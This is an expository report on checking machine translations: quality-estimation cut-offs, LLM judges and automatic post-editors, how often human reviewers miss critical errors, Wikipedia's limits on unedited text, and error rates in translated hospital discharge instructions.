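Few organisations will recruit 500 people to test a help page, and they don't need to. Castilho (2016), in *Acceptability of Machine Translated Enterprise Content*, collected ratings from real users through a survey on a software company's own help pages. This costs little, and if a page with good ratings turns out to contain a wrong instruction, a user loses a few minutes and perhaps calls the support line. The same goes for the library's page on reserving a book, since a confused reader can ask a librarian. When errors do so little harm, satisfied readers are a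 good enough reason to stay with the light level. They are not enough in the sleeping pill example, because patients could be satisfied with the text even if the warning were missing.

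## Using automatic quality scores to decide what a person reads

To find the missing warning in the sleeping pill leaflet, someone has to compare it with its source, but few organisations can afford to do that for everything they translate. Quality estimation helps them choose what to check. Software predicts how good a translation is from the source and the translation alone, without a human translation to compare it with:

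1. A program splits the text into segments, usually sentences.
2. A model scores the translation of each segment. Some scoring models have learned from translations that people rated. Others, known as LLM judges, are general language models with instructions to rate a translation.
3. Segments that score below a cut-off go to a post-editor.
4. The rest go out unread, or someone reads them quickly.

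The score estimates how good the translation is, not how much harm an error would do. A clumsy sentence about the manufacturer may well score lower than a fluent one that gives the wrong dose, so the organisation still has to decide which texts are suitable for this kind of sorting.

### Setting the cut-off

To set the cut-off, a bilingual person checks a sample of segments and marks the ones with errors that matter. Each possible cut-off would flag some share of the bad segments and some share of the good ones. Plotting these two shares against each other for every cut-off gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad segment scores worse than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

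Suppose a text has 1,000 segments, of which 20 contain critical errors. The score flags 200 segments, including 15 of the 20, and people read only those 200. Reading 200 segments at random would have caught only about 4 critical errors, so the score helps a lot, but 5 critical errors still go out unread, one for every 160 unread segments.

The table shows what happens if the cut-off moves. The figures are invented, and checking a segment costs 50 cents.

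| Segments flagged | Critical errors caught | Critical errors sent out unread | Cost of each extra error caught, euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 12 | 3.13 |
| 100 | 11 | 9 | 8.33 |
| 200 | 15 | 5 | 12.50 |
| 400 | 18 | 2 | 33.33 |
| 700 | 19 | 1 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 150 |

If the segments come from hotel reviews and each of these errors does about 100 euros of harm, it is worth reading 400 segments but not 700. If they come from dosage leaflets and an error does 50,000 euros of harm, it is worth spending 150 euros to catch even the last error, so people should read every segment and the score does not reduce their reading. The table assumes that post-editors correct every critical error they read, which is optimistic.

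The numbers in the second column are hard to know because most samples contain few critical errors. Even if a sample contains 20 and a cut-off catches 15 of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent. An organisation can collect more examples from past complaints and evaluations, or plant errors in good translations, although planted errors may be easier to detect than real ones.

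A cut-off may also stop working when conditions change. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly comparisons of translation software, introduced a task in 2026 for finding segments that people could publish without further human work. WMT26 (2026) counts a segment as error-free if annotators marked no errors in it and gave it at least 85 out of 100. The organisers warn participants not to apply this cut-off to scores from other sources without checking it.

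Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe an entry for this task. They could tune only on data from earlier years, and the annotators' method had changed, so they looked for a scorer that would still work reasonably well if the cut-off was slightly wrong, even if another scorer did better at its best cut-off. That seems a sensible choice for a translation office too, as does rechecking the cut-off whenever the translation system, the language or the type of text changes.

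### What physicians caught with a score and with a back-translation

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested quality estimation with people who could not read the translation. They took 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged each translation's accuracy and the clinical risk it posed. A trained model scored each translation from −1 to 1, and the researchers converted each score into one of three labels. They had set the cut-offs using ROC curves and 125 sentences that a bilingual physician had checked.

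| Label | Score | Sentences | Moderate or higher clinical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning consistent with the source | Above 0.101 | 14 | 2 |
| Most of the meaning kept | 0.072 to 0.101 | 10 | 5 |
| Only some of the meaning kept | Below 0.072 | 4 | 2 |

If a hospital had sent only the bottom group to a bilingual reviewer, the reviewer would have read 4 sentences and seen 2 of the 9 risky ones. If it had also sent the middle group, the reviewer would have read half the sentences and seen 7 of the 9. A random half would have included 4 or 5 risky sentences, so the labels were informative, but the hospital would still have sent out 2 risky translations with the best label.

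In the experiment, 65 physicians who knew no Chinese first decided without help whether to give each translation to a patient, and then decided again with an aid. Thirty saw the quality label, and 35 saw a back-translation, the Chinese translated back into English by the same system. For some of the sentences, the table gives the share of physicians who made the right decision.

| What the sentence told the patient | Clinical risk of the translation | With back-translation, per cent | With quality label, per cent |
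|---|---|---|---|
| An epilepsy diagnosis and which medicines to take | Life-threatening | 97 | 80 |
| The doses of two antibiotics | High | 94 | 53 |
| Surgeons had drained the patient's knee | High | 91 | 37 |
| To drink fluids | Moderate | 89 | 40 |
| Why the patient had fainted | Moderate | 80 | 23 |
| Not to drink or drive after taking a painkiller | Moderate | 71 | 43 |
| To avoid certain painkillers | Mild | 31 | 23 |

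Back-translation was far better than the quality label at exposing the dangerous errors, probably because it lets a physician see that a medicine or dose looks wrong, whereas a label gives them nothing to examine. But the label did more to help physicians accept good translations. On a score that rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones, the label raised their average from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, which was not significant.

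The physicians rated their confidence in the quality labels at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for back-translation. A hospital that asked its staff which aid they preferred might therefore choose the one that let more dangerous errors through.

Back-translation can also mislead, because the second translation can introduce a new error or hide one in the Chinese by repairing it. Mehandru and colleagues cite an experiment on booking hotel rooms in which back-translation made people more confident without improving the translations. Their own study covered one language pair and a few sentences, many chosen because they were hard to translate, and scoring models have improved since. Even so, the results give a hospital good reason not to treat a reassuring label as a medical check. When no bilingual person is available, a back-translation is a better aid than the label for spotting a dangerous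 mistake.

### Where radiology reports needed review

A newer study, *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), tested whether automatic quality scores could identify the documents that needed review. The researchers translated 310 German radiology reports into English with DeepL. Eight radiologists at a Heidelberg hospital compared the translations with the originals, rated them from 1 to 5 and corrected them. All eight reviewed the same 30 reports, and each of the other 280 had one reviewer.

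The radiologists rated 65 per cent of the translations good or excellent and 11 per cent poor or unusable. Some errors changed the diagnosis or the body part. DeepL translated "Mehrsklerosierung", which usually means denser bone, as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. It also translated a joint within a finger or toe as a joint at the base of a toe.

The researchers first counted a report as needing review if at least one of the eight radiologists had rated it 2 or lower, which was true of 18 of the 30 shared reports. None of the automatic scores reliably separated these from the other 12, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.65. When the researchers required low ratings from at least two radiologists, only 8 reports needed review. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1, then had AUCs of 0.79 and 0.77, while the older kinds of score stayed close to chance. With only 30 reports,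 the judges' true AUCs could be as low as 0.6 or above 0.9.

The ratings were also a problem, because the radiologists hardly agreed on them. Even the amount of text the radiologists had changed did not predict which reports had a low rating. Software cannot predict a rating well if the rating depends on who reads the report. The radiologists agreed much more about which words to correct, so corrections are a better target for prediction.

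The researchers therefore trained a model to predict which short passages a radiologist would edit. They trained it on the corrections to the 280 single-reader reports, plus artificial errors such as changed numbers and swapped body sides, and tested it on the 30 shared reports. For passages that at least six of the eight radiologists had edited, the AUC was 0.73. This is lower than the AUC of about 0.84 in the invented example with 1,000 segments, so a hospital that used this model to choose which fifth of the text to read should expect to miss more than a quarter of such passages.

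Seibold and colleagues see the model as a possible guide for a radiologist checking a report, though nobody has yet tested whether it would save time or prevent mistakes. They do not recommend using it to decide what a person reads. An edit also doesn't show that the original wording would have harmed a patient.

### Highlighted words for professional post-editors

Scores for single words can guide post-editors who still read the whole text. *QE4PE* compared three kinds of highlighting with no highlighting. One used a trained model to select the words, and another used the translation system's own uncertainty. The third marked words that earlier human post-editors had changed, which is about as good as highlighting could be. Twenty-four professionals edited biomedical abstracts and social media posts translated from English into Italian or Dutch.

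The researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as added negations and altered numbers. Post-editors who saw highlights corrected 16 to 20 per cent more of these errors than those who saw none. But no kind of highlighting made people consistently faster. Two-thirds of the translators with highlights worked more slowly on biomedical texts than they later did without highlights, while two-thirds worked faster on social media posts.

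Most of the translators did not notice the benefit and said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several found the highlights distracting because the marked words were often correct. Even the highlights based on human edits were unpopular. Only three translators worked with each version in each language, so the results for a particular kind of highlighting are uncertain.

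Highlighting is safer than leaving segments unread because a post-editor can still find an error that the software did not mark, unless they read only the coloured words. The Dutch group's edits did cluster around the highlights, although the group edited less overall than colleagues who had no highlights. For a text with serious risks, it makes sense to use highlights as a reminder and still require post-editors to compare every sentence with the source.

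### The latest scorers

LLM judges have improved quickly at scoring single segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLM judges were good at ranking whole translation systems, but that simple measures of similarity to a human translation did better on single segments. Those measures are no use for sorting raw output, since an organisation that already had a human translation would use it.

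In 2026 the order reversed. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) gives the WMT26 results alongside those of the company's own scorer. On a measure of agreement with human ratings of segments, where 1 is perfect, the best LLM judges reached about 0.74, the best similarity measures about 0.6, and COMETKiwi, a widely used trained scorer from 2022, 0.43. An office that set up its sorting a few years ago would probably gain a lot by changing its scorer.

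The judges reached 0.92 when ranking whole systems. A supplier may advertise that figure, which is relevant to choosing a translation system, but the decision to leave a sentence unread depends on the lower figure. These results also cover general quality across all segments, so they do not measure how many reversed doses a judge would catch.

The human ratings behind such figures are rough. Tencent had ten professional annotators rate 651 translations between English and Chinese on a scale from 0 to 100. For a typical translation, their scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points, compared with about 3 for repeated runs of Tencent's scorer. With a cut-off of 85, the same sentence could easily pass with one annotator and fail with another. The software's consistency is useful for applying one rule to a large job, but a scorer can also consistently give a mistranslation a high score.

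There are still many errors to find. WMT26 annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems and graded 49 per cent of them as major (*In the Blind*, 2026). The test texts were difficult, so everyday documents should have fewer errors.

### Language models as post-editors

A language model can also correct the translation itself, a task called automatic post-editing. *Exploring ChatGPT's potential for augmenting post-editing in machine translation across multiple domains* (Algaraady and Mahyoob, 2025) compares how ChatGPT-4o and two professionals each edited Google's Arabic translations of about 6,200 English words. Three other professionals judged the results. ChatGPT was faster and about as fluent, but the humans did better on most other measures.

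ChatGPT improved grammar and sentence structure in places, but it left some specialist terms uncorrected. For example, it kept an Arabic spelling of the English word "astigmatism" where the human editor used the Arabic term. It also introduced errors. It changed the raw output's correct "his health" to "their health" for a person with astigmatism, and in a story it turned one secret into several. There were few texts. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

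FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), which compares systems on English-to-Turkish scientific texts, reports that a small model trained for the task beat GPT-5.2 at post-editing with a glossary, but that models remained well behind human experts at using the experts' terminology. Lavie and colleagues found that correction systems could improve translations but struggled to keep their changes small, even when given information about where the errors were.

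An organisation has to count the errors an automatic post-editor adds as well as those it corrects. Suppose the post-editor corrects 15 of the 20 critical errors in the 1,000 segments but introduces 3 new ones, leaving 8. That is a big improvement on the raw output, but somebody who reads the 200 segments with the worst original scores may miss the new errors, because they could be in segments that were fine before. The scorer should therefore run after the automatic edit.

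Automatic post-editing can replace light post-editing for texts that need editing mainly to make them readable, such as hotel reviews or messages that someone will use only to decide what to translate properly. An organisation that does this has in effect decided that the text needs no human review, and it gets better raw output. Automatic post-editing can't replace light post-editing of the boiler notice, because the client is paying mainly for a person to compare the translation with the source.

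### When the scorer and the translator make the same mistakes

Suppose an automatic post-editor and a separate scorer each miss 5 of 20 critical errors. Only 1 or 2 errors should get past both if their misses are independent, but all 5 will if they miss the same ones. In that case the second check adds almost nothing, though it would look like an extra safeguard in a contract.

Software increasingly combines scoring and editing. *CompactQE* (2026) describes small language models that produce a score, mark the errors, suggest corrections and write a full edited version in a single pass. If such a model misunderstands a German medical term, it may approve the mistranslation and leave it in the edited text. Two separate models can also make the same mistakes. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a model that learned to detect errors from a stronger model's judgements, because training on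 human labels had helped only slightly. It could easily have learned the stronger model's mistakes too.

Quality scores are also less reliable if the translation system has already used a scorer. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that translates a text, tries to improve the translation, and has an LLM judge choose between versions. This can produce better translations, but once the judge has rejected the versions it could recognise as bad, the remaining errors are more likely to be ones it can't detect. Running the same judge again will therefore make the text look safer than it is. For a similar reason, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that automatic rankings may favour systems that use quality estimation to select their output.

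Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, found what may be another sign of this bias. Their LLM judge gave human post-edited translations an average rank of 1.3 among the competing systems, while translations that people had written from scratch ranked 13th on average. The judge may have ranked the post-edited translations higher for their extra polish, or for staying close to the source's wording, as machine translations often do. Kim and colleagues had no human ratings to test which explanation is right.

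Automatic checking can still help when the models share blind spots. Some errors are slips, such as a dropped "not", which a model may catch when it compares the two sentences again. Others come from missing knowledge, as may have happened with "Mehrsklerosierung", and a similar model is likely to repeat them. Nobody seems to have measured how many critical errors are of each kind, so multiplying two models' miss rates and promising a client the result would be unwise.

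An organisation can reduce the risk by scoring with a different company's model and by adding simple programs that do not evaluate language. One program can check that every number in the source also appears in the translation. Another can flag suspiciously short translations, which might have caught the missing driving warning. People still need to check the dangerous passages, whatever their scores, and a random sample of the segments that passed. Without that sample, the organisation could not tell whether the number of unread errors was really 5 or 15.

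## Checking what the reviewers missed

Post-editors miss many of the critical errors they read, though the arithmetic for sorting segments was based on their correcting all of them. In the *QE4PE* experiment, the six professionals who worked without highlights corrected only 44 per cent of the planted critical errors, while those with highlights corrected 60 to 63 per cent. For some of these errors, the table gives the share of post-editors who corrected each one, with a range for the three kinds of highlighting.

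| Planted error | Without highlights, per cent | With highlights, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Added content | 100 | 50 to 100 |
| Wrong number | 67 | 83 |
| Verb with the opposite meaning | 67 | 67 to 83 |
| Removed negation | 50 | 33 to 50 |
| Two numbers swapped | 17 | 33 to 67 |
| Wrong acronym (four errors) | 0 to 17 | 17 to 58 |

The removed negation turned a finding of no significant differences between patients' diagnoses into a finding of significant differences. Half of the unaided post-editors did not correct the error. They worked in a basic program without a glossary or spell-checker, which may explain some of their mistakes with acronyms, but they did not need a glossary to notice that a "no" was missing.

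### Why errors survive a careful reading

Fluent wording is part of the reason reviewers miss errors. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, gave 28 students in Japan a neural translation of a 486-word English text about Steve Jobs and asked for full post-editing. In an earlier experiment, similar students had edited an older, statistical translation of the same text. The neural version had 10 major errors and the statistical version had 31, but the students corrected 68 per cent of the errors in the neural version, compared with 78 per cent in the statistical one. Individual students corrected from 40 to 90 per cent. They had a week for the assignment, so time pressure probably explains little of this.

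The finished texts still had fewer major errors with the neural system, about three on average instead of seven. But more than half of the errors students left were in two of the 26 segments. In one, the source said that Gil Amelio of Apple "turned to" the company NeXT, and the Japanese translation said that he had moved there. The translation read naturally, and most students left it alone. In the other, the translation said that Jobs had become a member of *Toy Story*, when the film had credited him as executive producer. Students edited this sentence more than most, but some only changed it to say that he had invested money. More attention would help with the first kind of failure but not with the second, where the reviewer doesn't know the right answer.

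Yamada also cites a study of English-to-Italian post-editing in which people corrected 85 per cent of the errors, though a relatively high number of accuracy errors remained. In the study of French research abstracts by Minder and colleagues, subject experts corrected 72 per cent of the machine's errors, large and small, and translators corrected 54 per cent. The translators replaced another 9 per cent with different errors.

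Omissions are easy to miss because the remaining text can still read normally, and they were among the five most common types of error in the experts' finished abstracts. Training seems to help reviewers catch them. Zhang and Torres-Hostench (2022) found in *Training in machine translation post-editing for foreign language students* that trained students corrected more errors in less time than an untrained group, and that the gains were particularly clear for omissions. Accuracy errors remained among the harder ones to correct.

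Reviewers may also accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. It can affect clinicians checking AI-drafted messages as well as post-editors. *QE4PE* contains a hint of it in one translated sentence. All six unaided post-editors corrected the added content, but only three of the six whose highlights came from a trained model did so, and that model had not marked the error. However, the same group did slightly better than the unaided one on two other errors the model had missed, so the evidence for automation bias is weak.

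Pay can make this worse. Suppose a post-editor gets 60 euros for 2,000 words. Skimming them in two hours earns 30 euros an hour, while comparing every sentence with the original in four hours earns 15. The client may not be able to tell the two results apart. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* reports on OKA, an organisation that pays people to translate for Wikipedia. Its job posting offered 397 dollars a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week. Someone who translated 20 articles in 40 hours would have two hours for each and earn less than 5 dollars for it. Few people could check every fact in a long article on those terms, though this doesn't prove that the pay caused the errors.

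Translating from scratch isn't necessarily safer. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) found that trainees who post-edited produced better texts overall than those who translated without a machine.

### What a second reviewer adds

In this invented example, 20 of 200 medicine leaflets contain a dangerous error. A reviewer who finds 80 per cent of them leaves 4. If a second reviewer also finds 80 per cent, and the two miss errors independently, the number left is

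20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 on average.

Even then, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one dangerous leaflet gets through (1 − 0.96²⁰).

But errors are not equally hard to find. Suppose 16 of the 20 are obvious enough for any reviewer to have a 95 per cent chance of catching them, while the other 4 read so well that the chance is only 20 per cent. Each reviewer still finds 80 per cent on average, but the second and third reviewers now help much less:

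| Reviewers | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if 4 are hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 2.1 |

The planted errors in *QE4PE* followed this pattern. All six unaided post-editors missed the same three of the 13 errors, all wrong acronyms. If their misses had been independent, all six would have missed fewer than one error in common on average. Any two of them working as a pair would both have missed 39 per cent of the errors on average, compared with 32 per cent if their misses had been independent. This is only a rough guide, because three of them worked into Italian and three into Dutch. A second person would still have been well worth adding, since one alone missed 56 per cent.

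Difficult sentences can also stay wrong after someone has corrected them. *Translation Quality and Effort Prediction in Professional Machine Translation Post-Editing* (Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra, 2019) reports on texts from the European Commission's translation service. When a post-editor had corrected a mistranslation, a term or the style in a sentence, the reviser was likely to correct the same type of error in the same sentence. A second reviewer should therefore look closely at the sentences the first one changed, as well as those left alone.

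Someone acting as second reviewer may also edit more lightly. In the English-to-Czech experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, 17 professional reviewers received texts that others had already post-edited. The researchers mixed in some raw output and a finished human translation, and warned the reviewers that a text might be unedited machine translation. The table shows how similar each text was before and after editing, where 1 means identical.

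| Text | After a first-round post-editor | After a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of one system | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| The same system's output, already post-edited | – | 0.95 |
| Finished human translation | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The reviewers changed the raw output much less than the post-editors had. They also changed it less than they changed the human translation. They had been told to correct only real errors, which explains some of the difference. These scores don't show how many errors remained, but a client shouldn't rely on the second reviewer to make up for a missing first review.

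Choosing a second reviewer with different strengths from the first makes sense. In the study by Minder and colleagues, the experts were better at terminology, while the translators' versions were more faithful to the source's meaning. A pharmacist and a translator would probably miss fewer of the same errors in a leaflet than two translators would. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) similarly finds that people and language models have complementary strengths as post-editors, and concludes that combining them is likely to remove the most errors. That result is about the total number of errors, so it doesn't show that a model would find the four hard ones.

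### Seeded errors, blind review and fresh translations

To measure how much a reviewer misses, a manager can plant, or "seed", known errors in some texts before the review. Suppose the reviewer corrects 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80 per cent. If they also corrected 16 real dangerous errors, there were probably about 16 / 0.8 = 20 of them, so about 4 are left. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 66 to 90 per cent, so between 2 and 8 real errors could remain.

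The result depends on which errors the manager plants. The unaided post-editors in *QE4PE* would have scored 100 per cent on a test containing only additions like the one they all caught, and almost zero on a test of acronym errors. The best errors to plant are real machine errors that earlier reviewers missed. The manager also needs a list of every planted error so that, before a patient reads the leaflet, someone can remove any the reviewer didn't find.

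In a blind second review, two people work on the same raw output without seeing each other's corrections. If one finds 16 errors, the other finds 16, and 13 of these are the same, the estimated total is

16 × 16 / 13 ≈ 20.

Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It works only if the reviewers' misses are independent. With the four hard errors, the reviewers would share 14.6 finds on average, which gives an estimated total of 17.5. Together they would have found 17.4, so almost no errors would appear to be left when 2.6 dangerous leaflets remained. When reviewers miss the same errors, the estimate is too low, so a blind review is better for finding errors than for proving that none remain.

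A fresh translation is particularly good at exposing omissions. Somebody translates the source without seeing the machine's version, and a bilingual person compares the two. If the machine left out a warning, the fresh version will contain it. Retranslating everything by hand would cancel the savings from machine translation, but retranslating only the doses and warnings could be affordable. A second machine translation is much cheaper, though it may repeat the first system's mistakes.

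Reviewers can also read in two passes. In *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact* (2017), annotators first read the translation without the source and marked language problems, then compared it with the source to find errors of meaning. The article also cites research in which students revising texts with many grammatical errors focused on those errors and ignored larger problems. A separate pass for meaning should make reviewers less likely to do the same.

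### Edits and working time as proof of review

All these checks cost money, but edit distance, which measures how much the reviewer changed, can't replace them. A reviewer may leave a translation unchanged because it needs no changes or because they didn't read it. Of the 337 edited abstracts that Minder and colleagues collected, 13 were identical to the raw output, and edit distance can't show whether the post-editors read them.

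There is no normal amount of editing to compare with, either. The unaided post-editors in *QE4PE* changed about 5 per cent of the Italian text and 14 per cent of the Dutch, although both groups worked from the same English documents. Edit distance also leaves out changes that a post-editor made and then undid. Working time varies as well. In *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022), 18 professionals translated the same English texts into six languages, with and without machine translation. Post-editing was faster than translating from scratch, but the time it saved differed widely between languages and translation systems.

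Software can record more than the final changes. *QE4PE* logged when each person opened and left a segment and every key they pressed. Such logs can show that a review did not take place. If a leaflet and its source have 1,000 words each, and the reviewer had them open for two minutes, they can't have read both. A longer time is weaker evidence that the review did take place, because the reviewer may have taken a break. Zouhar and colleagues capped the recorded thinking time at 10 seconds per word because some post-editors had clearly taken breaks mid-document.

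A manager should also be careful about treating fast workers as careless. *QE4PE* found no clear relationship between how fast the professionals worked and how much they improved the text. Better evidence comes from a task that requires reading the source, such as copying the dose from both versions of each leaflet into a form. This takes about a minute, and any mismatch is immediately visible.

### Wikipedia's limit on unedited text

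Wikipedia uses the amount of editing to identify translations that may need more review. Volunteers have created more than 2 million articles with its Content Translation tool, which gives them a machine translation to correct and publish. The tool measures how much of the machine's text remains. Wikimedia Phabricator's *CX2*, a request on the site where the software's developers plan their work, introduced a warning for paragraphs with too much unmodified text, by default more than 50 per cent, to encourage people to review the translation.

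A second limit blocks publication of the whole article. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the default is 99 per cent, but each language's Wikipedia can change it. The developers meant this default to stop only the clearest vandalism. They later proposed lowering it to 95 per cent, the smallest change that any community had requested, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

Some communities wanted far more. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Make more strict the check for unmodified content for the whole document* set a limit of 30 per cent for Indonesian Wikipedia because poor translations were spreading there. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Remove Machine Translation from Content Translation on Indonesian Wikipedia* records that the community also decided to remove machine translation from the tool, and a related request mentions a limit of 70 per cent. These limits reflect how worried each community was,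 and none of the requests bases its limit on a count of errors at different levels of editing.

The developers also use deletion rates to adjust the limits. Velaga (2024), in *Variables Affecting Deletion Rate of Articles*, analysed about 500,000 translated articles from 2022 and 2023 for Wikimedia. If more editing meant better articles, editors should have deleted the least edited ones most often. The averages, which leave out people making their first edit, point the other way:

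| Average share of the article | Deleted, per cent | Kept, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 61 | 72 |
| Text changed by a person | 34 | 25 |

The pattern remained when Velaga accounted for the editor's experience, the article's length and the size of the Wikipedia. It doesn't show that editing makes articles worse, because people probably edit more when the raw output is bad, and editors also delete articles for plagiarism or because the subject is too obscure. The data also exclude articles that the limit blocked. Still, the figures don't support the idea that a stricter limit produces better articles, and there seems to be no published comparison of article quality before and after a change in the limit.

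Using deletion rates to set the limit is also risky. On Wikipedias outside the largest 50, editors deleted about 1.6 per cent of translated articles, compared with 7.4 per cent on those ranked 11th to 20th. Velaga thinks this is probably because small Wikipedias have too few active editors to check new articles. A limit based on deletions could therefore be loosest where articles are least likely to be checked.

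The boiler notice shows how such a limit can go wrong. By edit distance, the correct light edit kept about 95 per cent of the raw output, and the version polished without looking at the French kept about 69 per cent. A limit of 70 per cent would block the correct notice and allow the one that tells tenants to drain the system.

Wikimedia's developers have looked for other signs of review. Wikimedia Phabricator describes a way for users to mark a suspicious paragraph as reviewed, a plan to list translations just under the limit so that other editors can find them, and a proposal to limit "fast unreviewed translations". Checking speed would at least catch some people who can't have read the article, since a quarter of the translations in Velaga's data took four minutes or less, although some were very short.

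Wikipedia's editors responded to the OKA translations by counting errors instead. 404 Media reports that a translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked if another example is found. Editors may then delete that person's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it. The rule catches errors only after publication and needs volunteers to check the facts, but a translator can't get around it by swapping synonyms.

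### When to raise the review level for a type of text

If one reviewer misses several doses, the manager should first recheck that person's other work. The whole type of text needs a higher review level when the problem is likely to recur with other reviewers, which is the case if:

- several reviewers miss the same kind of critical error, whether real or planted
- reversed meanings or missing warnings remain in texts that someone did compare with the source
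- the measured catch rate is well below the one that the manager assumed when choosing the level
- people have started using the texts for something more demanding, such as treating patients from a translation meant for sorting letters

A random sample can easily miss rare errors, but one dangerous leaflet in a sample of 50 suggests there are others among the 150 unread ones. For texts that could injure someone, one confirmed critical error is enough reason to recheck the batch and use the higher level of review until a larger check finds none.

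Since both levels already cover the meaning of every sentence, moving from light to full post-editing may only improve the style. Giving the reviewer more time with the source text or adding a second reviewer with different knowledge is more useful. If the two reviewers together still miss dangerous errors in tests, a person should translate those texts from scratch, and someone else should check the result.

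## Medical translations, their error rates and the review US law requires

About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). When one of them leaves the hospital or takes a child home, staff hand over discharge instructions that explain what medicines to take, which symptoms are dangerous and whom to call. These instructions are a hard test for machine translation and the people who correct it, because families need them the same day and a wrong dose or missing warning could injure someone.

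### Errors in four languages

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translations with those from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural system built for translation. Both translated 34 sets of instructions, which Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families in 2023 and 2024, into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali. The hospital's language staff had preferred the neural system to a large language model in a small trial, and its informatics leaders worried that a language model might invent content.

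The researchers divided the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Other professional translators, who did not know which version came from the machine, scored the errors in each section from 1 to 5. They gave a 1 if an error would harm the patient, a 2 if it would impair care and a 3 if it would delay care. The researchers called all three "clinically impactful". Examples include a feeding tube that became a "test tube", a warning about "changes in sensation" after surgery that became "changes in poetry", and a missing instruction to take rescue medicine.

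The table shows the share of sections, and of whole sets of instructions, with at least one clinically impactful error.

| Language | Sections, machine, per cent | Sections, professional, per cent | Whole sets, machine, per cent | Whole sets, professional, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7 | 7 | 24 | 12 |
| Vietnamese | 41 | 14 | 82 | 38 |
| Chinese | 52 | 20 | 88 | 59 |
| Somali | 92 | 13 | 97 | 32 |

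Families receive whole sets, so the last two columns are closer to what they experience. More than half of the professionally translated Chinese sets contained an error that could at least delay care. A hospital that switches from machine to professional translation therefore still needs to check the result.

In Spanish, the machine and the professionals each had 10 faulty sections, which were spread over eight sets of instructions for the machine and four for the professionals. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only 34 sets, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The study is good evidence that the machine did about as well as professionals on a typical Spanish passage, and weaker evidence that this holds for a whole set of instructions.

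Comparisons between languages are also less certain than comparisons within one. The same translator scored both versions of each text, so a strict scorer would have penalised both, but the Chinese scorers may have been stricter than the Spanish ones. Some scorers may also have recognised the style of the machine translations.

The hospital tried to improve the system by giving it documents that its staff had already translated and approved, including 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. In a small test, only the Vietnamese output improved. The vendor did not offer this option for Somali, the language with the worst output.

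These figures give a rough estimate of the share of the machine's faulty sections a reviewer would have to correct to match the professionals. In Chinese, the machine had 77 faulty sections and the professionals 29, so the reviewer would have to correct 48 of the 77, or 62 per cent. The figure is 67 per cent for Vietnamese and 86 per cent for Somali. In the *QE4PE* experiment, unaided professionals corrected 44 per cent of the planted critical errors. They worked on different texts and languages, but their result is a reason to doubt that a quick check of the Chinese or Vietnamese would be enough. In Somali, the reviewer would have to rewrite nearly every section.

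### Three public tools and a conflicting result

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Emergency physicians wrote four short sets of instructions, on abdominal pain, chest pain, a wrist fracture and bleeding in pregnancy. Each tool translated all four into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, and one professional medical translator per language rated the translations.

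Copilot and Google Translate each produced three sets with potentially harmful content, two in Albanian and one in Portuguese. ChatGPT-4 produced none, which is encouraging, but it made only 12 translations. A tool that makes harmful errors in 22 per cent of its translations would still produce 12 harmless ones about 5 per cent of the time. ChatGPT-4 also left the word "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate" in the Albanian pregnancy instructions. The translator noted the omission but did not classify the text as harmful.

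Some of the comments would be useful in any hospital's instructions to post-editors. The Albanian and Portuguese translators wanted medicine names left in English so that patients could identify them at an American pharmacy. Under the TAUS rules for full post-editing, a term stays untranslated only if it is on the client's list, so the hospital has to put medicine names on that list. The translators also objected to Google Translate leaving "PCP" (primary care physician) in English. A patient who doesn't recognise the abbreviation won't know whom to call.

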